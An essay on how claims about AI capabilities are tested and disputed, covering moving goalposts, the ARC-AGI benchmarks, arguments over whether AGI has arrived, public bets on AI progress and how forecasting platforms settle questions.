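Researchers use a test as a proxy for a wider ability that they can't measure directly. How well the test measures that ability is its construct validity. A lawyer who passes the bar exam can usually also interview a client and notice that a document is missing, because the same years of study and practice taught all three. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, but it had not learned law the way a student does, so the exam, though still a fair test of people, didn't show whether GPT-4 had the other skills.

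Sometimes people notice what they had been taking for granted only after an AI passes a test. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on this question, gives an example from a graduate seminar on friendship with chatbots. A student with close friends online noticed that they all expected to meet in person if one of them ever travelled nearby, which a chatbot could never do. No one had listed this as a condition of friendship before, but that would be a silly reason to reject it. Still, a sceptic can discover a condition like this after every success, so there has to be some limit on adding them.

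In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell a justified change from an evasion. He held that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up and a belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. He had no objection to such adjustments. He called a programme progressive if they predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

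The prediction of Neptune was progressive. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the two astronomers who calculated where it should be, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit also didn't fit Newton's laws. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and never found it, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit without it. Le Verrier's reasoning was equally respectable both times, because he told people where to look, but only the discovery of Neptune supported Newton's laws.

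*Summits and Goalposts* applies the distinction to AI. A critic who answers a machine's success with a better theory and a new measurement is doing what the astronomers did, while one who only adds reasons why the success doesn't count is protecting a conclusion. A known weakness of Lakatos's rule is that it sets no deadline. A degenerating programme can recover, so the rule is a test of how well people have defended an idea so far, and a badly defended idea may still be true.

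### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI series is the best example of a deliberate and justified change of test. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a test of it should use problems nobody can prepare for. Each problem in his first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy. The third version is a set of small video games with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

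| Version | Launch | What it was meant to test | Best AI score around launch | Best AI score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Finding a rule from a few examples | about 5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Combining rules and interpreting symbols | under 5% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring, modelling, setting goals, planning | 0.51% | 100% |

The late scores come from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The starting score for the third version comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

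The makers of ARC-AGI said beforehand what each version was for. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, described the skills that ARC-AGI-3 would test two months before its launch. It also claimed that the reasoning of the best AI systems remained "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". If so, those systems should have done badly on games that no training data covered, as they did in March.

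A low score at launch is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The designers know what current models are bad at and can choose their puzzles accordingly, so predicting a low score carried little risk. It was much harder to predict how long a test would last. The first version lasted five years, while language models grew enormously, until OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored about 80% in late 2024. This supported Chollet's claim that making models bigger would not be enough. The second version lasted about a year and the third less than six months, so anyone who took the low scores of March 2026 as a sign of a deep limit was soon shown to be wrong.

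The foundation also made a testable prediction that even an AI which solved the games would need many more moves than a person, and it based the scoring on the number of moves. It had about 500 members of the public play, and set the standard for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra beat that standard on 96% of levels in September 2026, with about half as many moves on average. In the same post, the foundation acknowledged that its forecast had failed, called the result "a major milestone worth celebrating" and said that Astra "clears this bar". It also said that this was not AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do most of what a human mind can). It had already said at launch that a full score would not prove AGI.

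Enthusiasts changed this test too. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected to the test conditions. Under the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. OpenAI wanted its model to keep its earlier reasoning as well, and to condense long sessions instead of losing them. This objection was sound, although a company that blames the test after a bad score deserves some suspicion. The human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next, and the change made a measurable difference. Zeng and colleagues went further and had the same model write each game's rules as a program and check them against what happened. Its score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%.

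ARC Prize now publishes results under both conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 70.3% and 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. Sceptics and enthusiasts can each correctly quote the figures that suit them, as long as they name the conditions.

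A later result has answered another objection. Critics could call o3's best run on the first version of ARC-AGI brute force because it cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87% on the second version using an open model and four modest graphics cards, with a twelve-hour limit and no internet access.

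ARC Prize says it will keep extending its tests as AI advances, so passing one can't show that AGI has arrived, but failing one shows that it hasn't. "Not yet AGI" would therefore be unfalsifiable if Chollet had not said what would change his mind. In 2024 he wrote that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That rule will be harder to apply to the next version. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is about inventing new ideas. If most people can't do its tasks, then under Chollet's rule a machine's failure won't show that AGI hasn't arrived.

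### Four checks for a changed test

These cases suggest four things to ask when someone replaces a test that a machine has passed.

*Was the objection on record before the result?* If it was, the objector didn't invent it to avoid conceding. The same person must have raised it earlier, which is true of Block but not of Floridi. A new objection, such as the student's remark about friendship, may still be good, but it needs more support from the other checks.

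*Does the new test come with a risky prediction?* The objector should say what a machine will fail to do, and preferably for how long. Hut did this for Go, and ARC Prize did it with its count of moves. Both predictions failed, which doesn't count against the change of test unless the objector then ignores the failure.

*Would people pass the new test?* A test that most people fail can't show that machines lack something people have. It can show that machines are not yet as good as experts, if the claim was about experts. Even the Turing test has this problem, since judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in most games where it was told to adopt a persona.

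One sign that a change of test is justified is that the objector admits a machine passed the old one. Hofstadter and ARC Prize both said plainly that a machine had done something they had thought it wouldn't. Without that admission, a listener can't tell whether the new test is meant to add to the old one or to make people forget it.

A change of test that fails all four checks is very probably an evasion. A single failure is only a reason to ask more questions. If the change passes all four, the next result will count as evidence about the sceptic's claim, though the sceptic may still be wrong about AI.

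### Whether AGI has already arrived

Enthusiasts can move the goalposts by loosening a definition until present systems meet it. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that large language models already have general intelligence. They started from a common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, writing for their university, they sorted the evidence into three levels: adequate conversation, then olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, then revolutionary discoveries. They held that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that few people ever reach the third.

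Their argument is strong on whether people would pass the tests set for machines. They point out that critics expect machines to be perfectly reliable or make great discoveries, yet no one denies that a person who does neither has general intelligence. They also reject the requirement to have a body, citing Stephen Hawking, and the requirement to act unprompted, since an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent.

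Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that the definition starts from what humans can do, yet Chen and colleagues call it "an anthropocentric bias" to require abilities that involve a body. They also don't count slow learning against models. Models need far more examples than children do, but Chen and colleagues say a chess master who took ten years to get good is no worse than one who took a single year. That is true of chess masters, but Chollet had already defined intelligence as the speed of learning in 2019. Each exclusion has some merit, but all of them bring the standard closer to what models could already do.

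Seven weeks later, ARC-AGI-3 provided an unplanned test of Chen and colleagues' claim that models could do almost all human cognitive tasks. If they were right, models should have coped with it, since members of the public had solved every game. The best model scored 0.51%. This did not refute the claim, because "almost all" allows for exceptions and part of the failure came from the test conditions. But it was evidence against the claim, because such a low score was more likely if the claim was false than if it was true. Since September, models have scored high enough that ARC-AGI-3 no longer counts against calling today's models AGI. The earlier score still counts against the February claim, which was about the models available then.

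The critics need checking as well. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and two colleagues replied that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. The preprint of their reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, credits models with solving some open problems in mathematics. Flexibility was also part of the idea of AGI long before 2026. To make flexibility a test, Marcus would have to name an unfamiliar job that an ordinary person could learn in, say, a week and that he expects a model to fail at.

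*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post written that same week, argues that the question is at fault because human-level intelligence combines many abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. This seems right, and the dates people give for AGI support it. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* said in 2023 that language models had achieved generality, meaning that they were not confined to a single task. OpenAI's charter sets a much stricter standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Money depends on the answer, too. According to Scientific American, an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft sends any declaration of AGI by OpenAI to a panel of experts. The magazine asked how the experts would decide, and they will need criteria to do so.

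Enthusiasts can also evade a failed prediction by postponing its date. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Both predictions had deadlines, so anyone could see that they had failed. An enthusiast who misses a date and only names a later one has learned nothing from the miss. A better reply would explain the delay and name something that should happen well before the new date, so that people can start checking the new prediction early.

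## How bets on AI limits were worded and settled

People who disagree about what AI will be able to do sometimes bet on it. They have to agree on terms, a deadline and usually a judge, so a bet shows how a claim about AI's limits changes when the person making it has to be specific. Three well-documented bets began between June 2022 and March 2025. The sceptic has lost two of them, on drawing pictures and on writing mathematics papers. The third, on ten tasks ranging from watching a film to making great discoveries, runs until the end of 2027.

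### Alexander and Vitor on pictures

In June 2022 the best-known image generator was OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which draws a picture from a written prompt. It was poor at compositionality, which means putting the parts of a description together correctly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. It drew spheres, cubes and the right colours, but mixed up which went where. Alexander expected such problems to go away after a few months of research.

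A commenter called Vitor thought this naive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Vitor blamed the failures on the lack of "an actual internal world model" and called truly solving them "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence. Vitor offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to operationalize the claim, that is, how to turn it into a specified test with a yes-or-no result.

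Alexander suggested giving the best image model available on 1 June 2025 five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
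- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt, which made the test easier than a single try. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the ten was "correct in every particular", and Alexander needed three successes to win. The loser would pay $100. If the bettors disagreed about the result, Gwern, a writer on AI, would decide.

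Three months later Alexander declared victory in an Astral Codex Ten post, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Staff at Google had run the prompts through Imagen, a model the public couldn't yet use. Imagen would not draw people, so robots took their place. Alexander counted the cat, llama and basketball pictures as successes, although he admitted that the basketball picture was only "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer" and pointed to its little hat. He was more lenient with Imagen, which could win him the bet, than with DALL-E 2, which would have failed anyway. In the same post he refused to give DALL-E 2 credit for a farmer standing in front of a cathedral instead of inside it.

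Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff judge the pictures. They decided that only the cat picture qualified. Alexander accepted their verdict and agreed to wait the full three years.

Chen repeated the test with newer models in January 2024 and reported the results in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024). Five raters judged every picture. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine pictures out of ten and the farmer in two, but never put a bell on the llama's tail or a key in the raven's mouth. Midjourney failed on all fifty of its pictures. The raters also found the cat prompt ambiguous because the man could be the one wearing the top hat, though most of them took the cat to be wearing it.

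Whether DALL-E 3 had won then depended on the prompt about the astronaut and the fox. Two of its pictures came close. Chen showed them to staff who write detailed image descriptions and asked what they saw. He didn't tell them the prompt, so they couldn't talk themselves into seeing what it described. In one picture they saw a fox in lipstick floating in front of the astronaut. In the other they saw an astronaut holding a fox that had its tongue out, or perhaps a cherry in its mouth. Each picture had half of the prompt right.

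| Date | Model | Alexander's own score | Outside verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0 (Chen) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | 1 (Chen's staff) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | – | 2 (Chen's staff) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | – |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Win for Alexander (Gwern) |

The 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that a model would win during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", but the answer was no. Users of prediction markets had put the chance at 62%, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they were outraged by the verdict and that one insulted Chen. The outcome favours the 62% forecast, which made a "no" 3.8 times as probable as the 90% forecast did (38% against 10%). But it is weak evidence of how fast AI was improving, because the forecasters had to guess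 how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get, and one better picture of a fox would have reversed the answer.

In December 2024 Alexander scored Imagen 3 at three out of five. He tried to get Chen's opinion but heard nothing, and this time he left the bet open. On 1 June 2025 a reader put the prompts to ChatGPT's 4o model, which got all five right. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won", and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander now thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some pictures right by coincidence.

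The result is strong evidence against Vitor's view that the problem was AI-complete, because a model solved these prompts without having human-level intelligence. It doesn't show whether 4o has an internal world model. The five prompts had been on a popular blog for three years, and the terms didn't require new ones of the same difficulty. When Alexander tried a much longer prompt, with the fox, the basketball, the raven, the key and a newspaper headline in one picture, 4o still made mistakes. He took this as a difference of degree, like a person's limited working memory. Someone on Vitor's side could take it as a sign that something is still missing, and the bet gives no way to decide between these interpretations.

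Alexander's original forecast was wrong too, but he won the bet because it gave him three years. He had expected a few months of research to be enough, and nineteen months later the better of the two models Chen tested still fell short.

### Litt and Besiroglu on mathematics papers

In March 2025, Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt was making fun of AI hype on social media when Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a bet. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Besiroglu put up $250 that by 2030 AI would be able to write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, and Litt put up $750 that it would not. Litt thought it likely that AI would help with such a paper by then, but "quite unlikely" that it could produce one on its own.

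The two men worked out the terms in public posts, and they later described them in different ways.

| Version | Standard | Cost limit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu, March 2025 | Number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals* in 2025 | $100,000 of computing per paper | March 2030 |
| Litt, February 2026 | Papers as good as "the best few papers published in 2025" | Similar to the cost of human experts | 2030 |
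| Litt, August 2026 | Number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals* in 2025 | None mentioned | 2030 |

Besiroglu's version is *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), a question he set up on the forecasting site Manifold. Litt's February version, which Marginal Revolution quoted, sets a much higher standard. One Manifold trader estimated that the journal publishes around forty papers a year, so an AI that could write a typical one would meet Besiroglu's standard but might fall far short of "the best few". The two cost limits are closer than they look, because $100,000 was, as Litt explained, a rough guess at the cost of having a top mathematician produce such a paper.

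Traders soon found other gaps. One asked whether a single paper would be enough. Besiroglu replied by posting ChatGPT's reading of the terms, and the trader asked why he needed a chatbot to interpret a question he had written. Litt then gave his own answer. He said the bet was about a capability, so AI would have to be able to do it repeatedly, but one proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would be enough if the AI found it autonomously. He also said models might write great papers in only some parts of number theory, and he didn't know how he would rule in that case.

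The terms made Litt the judge of his own bet. He reduced the conflict of interest by saying he meant to give Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear.

The outcome of the bet became unclear in 2026. In May OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said he would recommend the disproof to the *Annals* without hesitation. But the problem is in geometry, and the bet was about number theory. On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten more problems, each with no progress on its main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company put the cost at under $2,000 each but didn't say how many attempts at that cost had failed. On one trader's reading of Besiroglu's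 terms, failed attempts count towards the price of a paper. Even then, $100,000 would pay for fifty attempts at $2,000, so one success in fifty would have been enough.

Litt conceded within days, more than three years before the deadline, although the *Annals* had not accepted an AI-generated paper. He said that what he had bet against "still has not happened", but he expected it very soon.

Litt told Be Giant that he had expected the models to do mathematics "in a slightly more human way". In 2025 the models already had far more mathematical knowledge than any mathematician. A person with that knowledge would almost certainly have been doing excellent work, but the models weren't, so Litt inferred they lacked other abilities that good research needs. He also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead the models became very good at a small part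 of what mathematicians do, and their strengths made up for skills they still lacked.

This meant Litt could have held out until 2030. He had described the bet as a stand-in for whether the best models had an absolute advantage over top mathematicians, and in August they plainly didn't in most of the subject. But he conceded when he no longer believed he would win, which is what one would want from someone trying to be right about AI.

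An early concession, though, records what the loser now expects, and nobody goes on to apply the terms. That leaves questions open, such as whether the AI must write the paper or only find the result. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar forecast, made in January, which gave AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue within the year. By August the forecaster thought that AI had done it "in spirit", but several people objected that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper.

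It is also unclear how much help "autonomously" allows. One Manifold trader had been wary of betting because a company might claim success while people secretly guided the model. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the example Litt had given, came in November, but Levent Alpöge had steered Claude towards it. Besiroglu's terms rule out detailed mathematical guidance. If the bet had still been open, Litt would have had to decide whether Alpöge had helped too much.

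### Marcus's list for 2029

Gary Marcus has been trying to get enthusiasts to bet for longer. In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, reminded Musk of his poor record with dates. He then listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029, which The Next Web (2022) says he arranged from the easiest for most people to the most expert:

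- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

To win, Musk would have needed three of the five. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that other people added money until the offer reached half a million dollars. Musk didn't answer.

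These claims lacked details that had to be filled in before anyone could forecast them. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* sets the date at the end of 2029, because "in 2029" could have meant the start or the end of the year. "Arbitrary proofs" had no pass mark, so the question sets one at 75% of the proofs posted that year in the mathematics sections of the preprint site arXiv. The question's creator is the judge in place of Marcus. Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* has the same judge and also uses the end of the year, but it sets no number for "reliably".

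### Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks

Marcus found an opponent in December 2024. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* keeps four of the five tasks from 2022 and leaves out cooking so that the bet doesn't depend on robots. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses.

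A panel acceptable to both men will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They must judge whether each task was feasible with modest resources, which the terms suggest means a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. AI can therefore pass a task even if no company has attempted it. The terms allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. These provisions are sensible, but the panel will have to estimate a lot.

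Marcus and Brundage also amended the terms after publishing them. Biographies and obituaries now have to match those in the New York Times in length and quality. The proof task changed more, after Litt raised concerns about it with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had framed it. The proofs may now rely only on mathematics that is already in formal libraries or that can be reached with a limited number of extra pages of reading, a number still given as "TBA". The AI must also convert every one of 20 papers from different fields.

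To pass the test in the bet, a system must handle all 20 papers. A system that handles 97% of such papers would pass only about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). One that handles 75%, enough for a yes on Manifold, would pass about three times in a thousand. The papers in the bet should be easier, since they build only on formalised mathematics, but the bet and the Manifold market are still very different tests, even though both come from the same sentence by Marcus.

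The panel hasn't ruled on anything yet, so the last column of this table is an estimate.

| Task | Can a judge check it? | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film | Mostly, but not "know when to laugh" | Probably close |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | Mostly | Probably met |
| 3. Write biographies and obituaries | The facts, but not "engaging" | Doubtful |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game | Mostly | Close |
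| 5. Write legal briefs | Invented cases, but not "persuasive" | Unclear |
| 6. Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Bugs, but hardly their absence | Unclear |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books | No | Not met |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No | Not met |
| 9. Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | No | Disputed |
| 10. Convert proofs into checkable form | Yes, 20 papers out of 20 | Close |

At the end of 2025 AI was still far from completing eight of the tasks. Marcus had predicted that no single system would do more than four by then, and Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged him right, adding that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In 2026 AI progressed most on games and proofs. The best models now solve the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. They have also finished commercial games, and Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Fable completed Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours.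 Agents in one project did much worse at the card game Slay the Spire, winning six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 two levels up. Willison notes that OpenAI's ten August proofs came with versions in Lean. But the bet would presumably require the code to state each paper's main theorem, and some of OpenAI's October code did not.

The bets on legal briefs and code are hard to settle mostly because of their wording. Models write both, but the terms don't say how many briefs must be free of invented cases, and ordinary testing can find bugs but can't show that none are left. Prizewinning books look some way off because the models themselves are weak at prose. In August, Planned Obsolescence still called the writing of AI agents poor, in a remark about research papers.

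Brundage wins if AI does eight of the ten tasks. Three of them depend on comparison with a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize, so even if AI does the other seven, it must also do one of those three. A reader who noticed how hard they are commented on the original post that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

Discovery is the most likely of the three to go Brundage's way, but people already disagree about it. The terms require "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with "little or no human involvement". Few people would call the Riemann proof unimportant. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that for three decades people had named it as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But Marcus points to Alpöge's guidance and objects that, as far as he has heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing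 centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) is far more enthusiastic in tone about November's results, but it also says that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Marcus can fairly raise both objections, because both conditions were in the bet two years before the proof. However, the terms don't specify how much guidance counts as "little", and they leave it to the panel to decide what shifts a paradigm.

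### What the odds say about belief

A bet also shows how confident each side is, at least roughly. Suppose someone risks an amount L to win an amount W and thinks the chance of winning is p. On average the bet makes money if p × W is more than (1 − p) × L, which works out as

p > L ÷ (L + W)

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he should expect to profit only if his chance of winning is above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. Litt risked $750 to win $250, which made sense only if he was more than 75% sure that AI would fall short. Besiroglu, who took the other side, needed more than a 25% chance of winning. Alexander and Vitor each risked $100 to win $100, so each should have thought his own side more likely than not.

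These figures are minimums. Marcus needs only a 9% chance of beating Brundage to justify his bet, and he would take it whether he thought his chance was 10% or 99%. Marcus and Brundage later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The request is reasonable because the terms of a bet only put one side's belief above a certain figure and the other side's below it. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), gives that figure next to the stakes. Remmelt risks $5,000 to win $25,000 if the market crashes by the end of 2026, so he should think a crash is more than 16.67% likely, and his opponent should think it is less likely than that.

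Brundage and his opponent have both promised to donate their full stakes whatever happens, so Brundage gives away $20,000 even if he wins, and the winner only chooses where the money goes. If he would have given that sum to his own favourite charity anyway, the 91% still applies. But losing the choice of charity hurts less than losing the money, and the attention a public bet brings may be worth more to either man than the stakes. It may also be worth more to Litt than his $750.

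Forecasters favored Marcus over Brundage from the start. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of the five tasks on Marcus's 2022 list before 2030. The forecasts are consistent because the 2022 list sets a much lower bar, requiring only three of five tasks and allowing two more years. Marcus greatly improved his chances between the two bets by changing the list and the pass mark, which matters to anyone who quotes "Marcus's bet" as a measure of progress.

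### Why some endings were quiet

People disputed the image bet in 2022 and 2024 but not in 2025. The margin explains this better than careful wording does, since the prompts, the pass mark and the official judge stayed the same for three years. Alexander needed a score of three, and the disputes were about whether a model had scored one, two or three. Once a model scored five, the shade of a basketball no longer mattered, because he would have won without that point.

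Whether people accept a verdict also depends on who benefits from it. Alexander's 2022 claim met with disbelief partly because he was scoring pictures in his own favour. Chen was more believable when he ruled that DALL-E 3 had failed, since he too expected AI to pass by 2025. Litt's bet had loose terms and several versions, and he judged it himself. Those conditions seem likely to cause a dispute, but the bet ended quietly because he ruled against himself. If he had declared himself the winner in 2030 on the same terms, Besiroglu would have had good reason to object.

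Bettors can avoid most of this by relying on published scores. Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett took the cautious side of an earlier bet. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists its conditions, such as a score above 80% on every task of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, which a stranger could check in a minute. But a high score on a multiple-choice test is much weaker evidence of what AI can do than an *Annals* paper, and people who care about the larger question may prefer to argue about that instead.

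Marcus and Brundage have chosen the larger question, and their result could easily be close. If AI manages the seven more ordinary tasks, the bet may depend on how much a person helped with one discovery. They have a year left to agree on how much human help to allow, and they could test a proposed limit against Alpöge's account of his work with Claude.

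## How forecasting platforms word and settle questions about AI

Marcus and Brundage can still amend their bet because only two people have to agree. On a forecasting platform, hundreds or thousands of people may be predicting on the same wording, and they can't all renegotiate it when someone finds a gap. So it matters a lot who settles the question and what anyone can do about a bad decision.

### Who settles a question, and who can object

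| Platform | Stakes | Who settles | What someone who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Points for accuracy | The site's administrators | Tag them in a comment |
| Manifold | Play money | Whoever created the market | Ask the moderators, who correct only clear errors |
| Kalshi | Real money | Kalshi's staff, or a committee of its board | Email Kalshi or complain in public |
| Polymarket (international) | Real money | Anyone whose proposed answer goes unchallenged, or else a vote | Post a $750 bond |

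Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the written text wherever they can. If they can't establish what happened, they settle the question as "Ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the question didn't allow for them, they annul it. Nobody gains or loses points in either case. The administrators sometimes correct a settlement, but they expect stronger evidence from people who mention a flaw only after the question has closed. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus names a person or panel, called a Resolution Council, to decide.

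On Manifold, anyone can create a market and then decide how it resolves. James, one of the founders, said this set the site apart from rivals, which concentrated on objective criteria. Under Manifold's guidance, moderators can settle an obvious case if the creator has been inactive on the site for two weeks or ignores a message for a day. In an unclear case, three moderators must agree, or they cancel the market. They leave a creator's doubtful ruling alone if someone could defend it, "even if poorly". A creator who profits heavily from such a ruling gets only a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious.

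Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange. According to its *Market Outcomes*, each contract names a source, such as a government agency or a sports league, and Kalshi applies the contract's rules to what that source publishes. Under Kalshi's rulebook (Kalshi, 2026), an Outcome Review Committee makes the final decision once a review begins, but the contract terms leave starting a review to Kalshi's "sole discretion". Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, found no independent appeal. In January 2026 Kalshi settled several American football markets incorrectly and returned only the stakes to some winners. It paid them in full after a journalist's coverage of the mistake drew more than a million views.

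Polymarket's international site has an appeals process, though it is expensive to use. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a $750 bond, and the answer stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. The first dispute restarts the process, and a second sends the question to holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, who vote in proportion to how much they own. Voters in the minority can lose some of their holdings, so they have a financial reason to vote the way they expect others to. This gives the right answer as long as voters expect each other to be honest. According to Shepstone, about 98.5% of markets never reach a vote.

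Votes can go badly wrong, however. In March 2025 one holder controlled an estimated quarter of the vote on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The voters settled the market as yes, although no one had confirmed a deal, and Polymarket gave no refunds. (On its separate US site, Polymarket's own staff decide.)

Two platforms can also settle the same question differently. Before the Super Bowl in February 2026, people bet on Polymarket and Kalshi on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform. At half-time she danced on stage and appeared to mouth the lyrics. Polymarket ruled that she had performed and paid $1 on every "yes" contract. Kalshi called the outcome unresolvable and, as its rules allow, settled at the last traded price, paying 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no".

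Questions about general intelligence will cause more trouble than the one about half-time dancing, because no official body announces that a machine has become intelligent the way a football league publishes final scores.

### The "weakly general AI" question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus when somebody would devise, test and publicly announce an AI that could do four things. About 1,800 people have made forecasts. The table follows the original wording, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces.

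| Test | What counts as a pass | What makes it hard to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | "Reliably" passing a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Nobody awards the prize any more |
| Winograd schemas | 90% or more on a robust set | The choice of set is open |
| SAT mathematics | 75th percentile, working from images of the pages | Fewer than ten SAT exams may be in the training data |
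| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Somebody has to set it up and count the hours |

Anthony meant all four to be easy for a typical college-educated person, although three-quarters of SAT takers score below his pass mark in mathematics. They looked like good choices in 2020 because each relied on a number or a known standard, and no single system was close to doing them all.

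The SAT condition has become the least workable. Anthony wanted to exclude a system that had practised on past papers, a reasonable precaution against contamination. But companies now train their models on much of the public internet, where SAT papers are easy to find, and they seldom publish a list of their training data. Outsiders therefore can't check the condition, and most leading models probably break it. Under a literal reading, Claude could fail the school mathematics requirement even though it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that same year.

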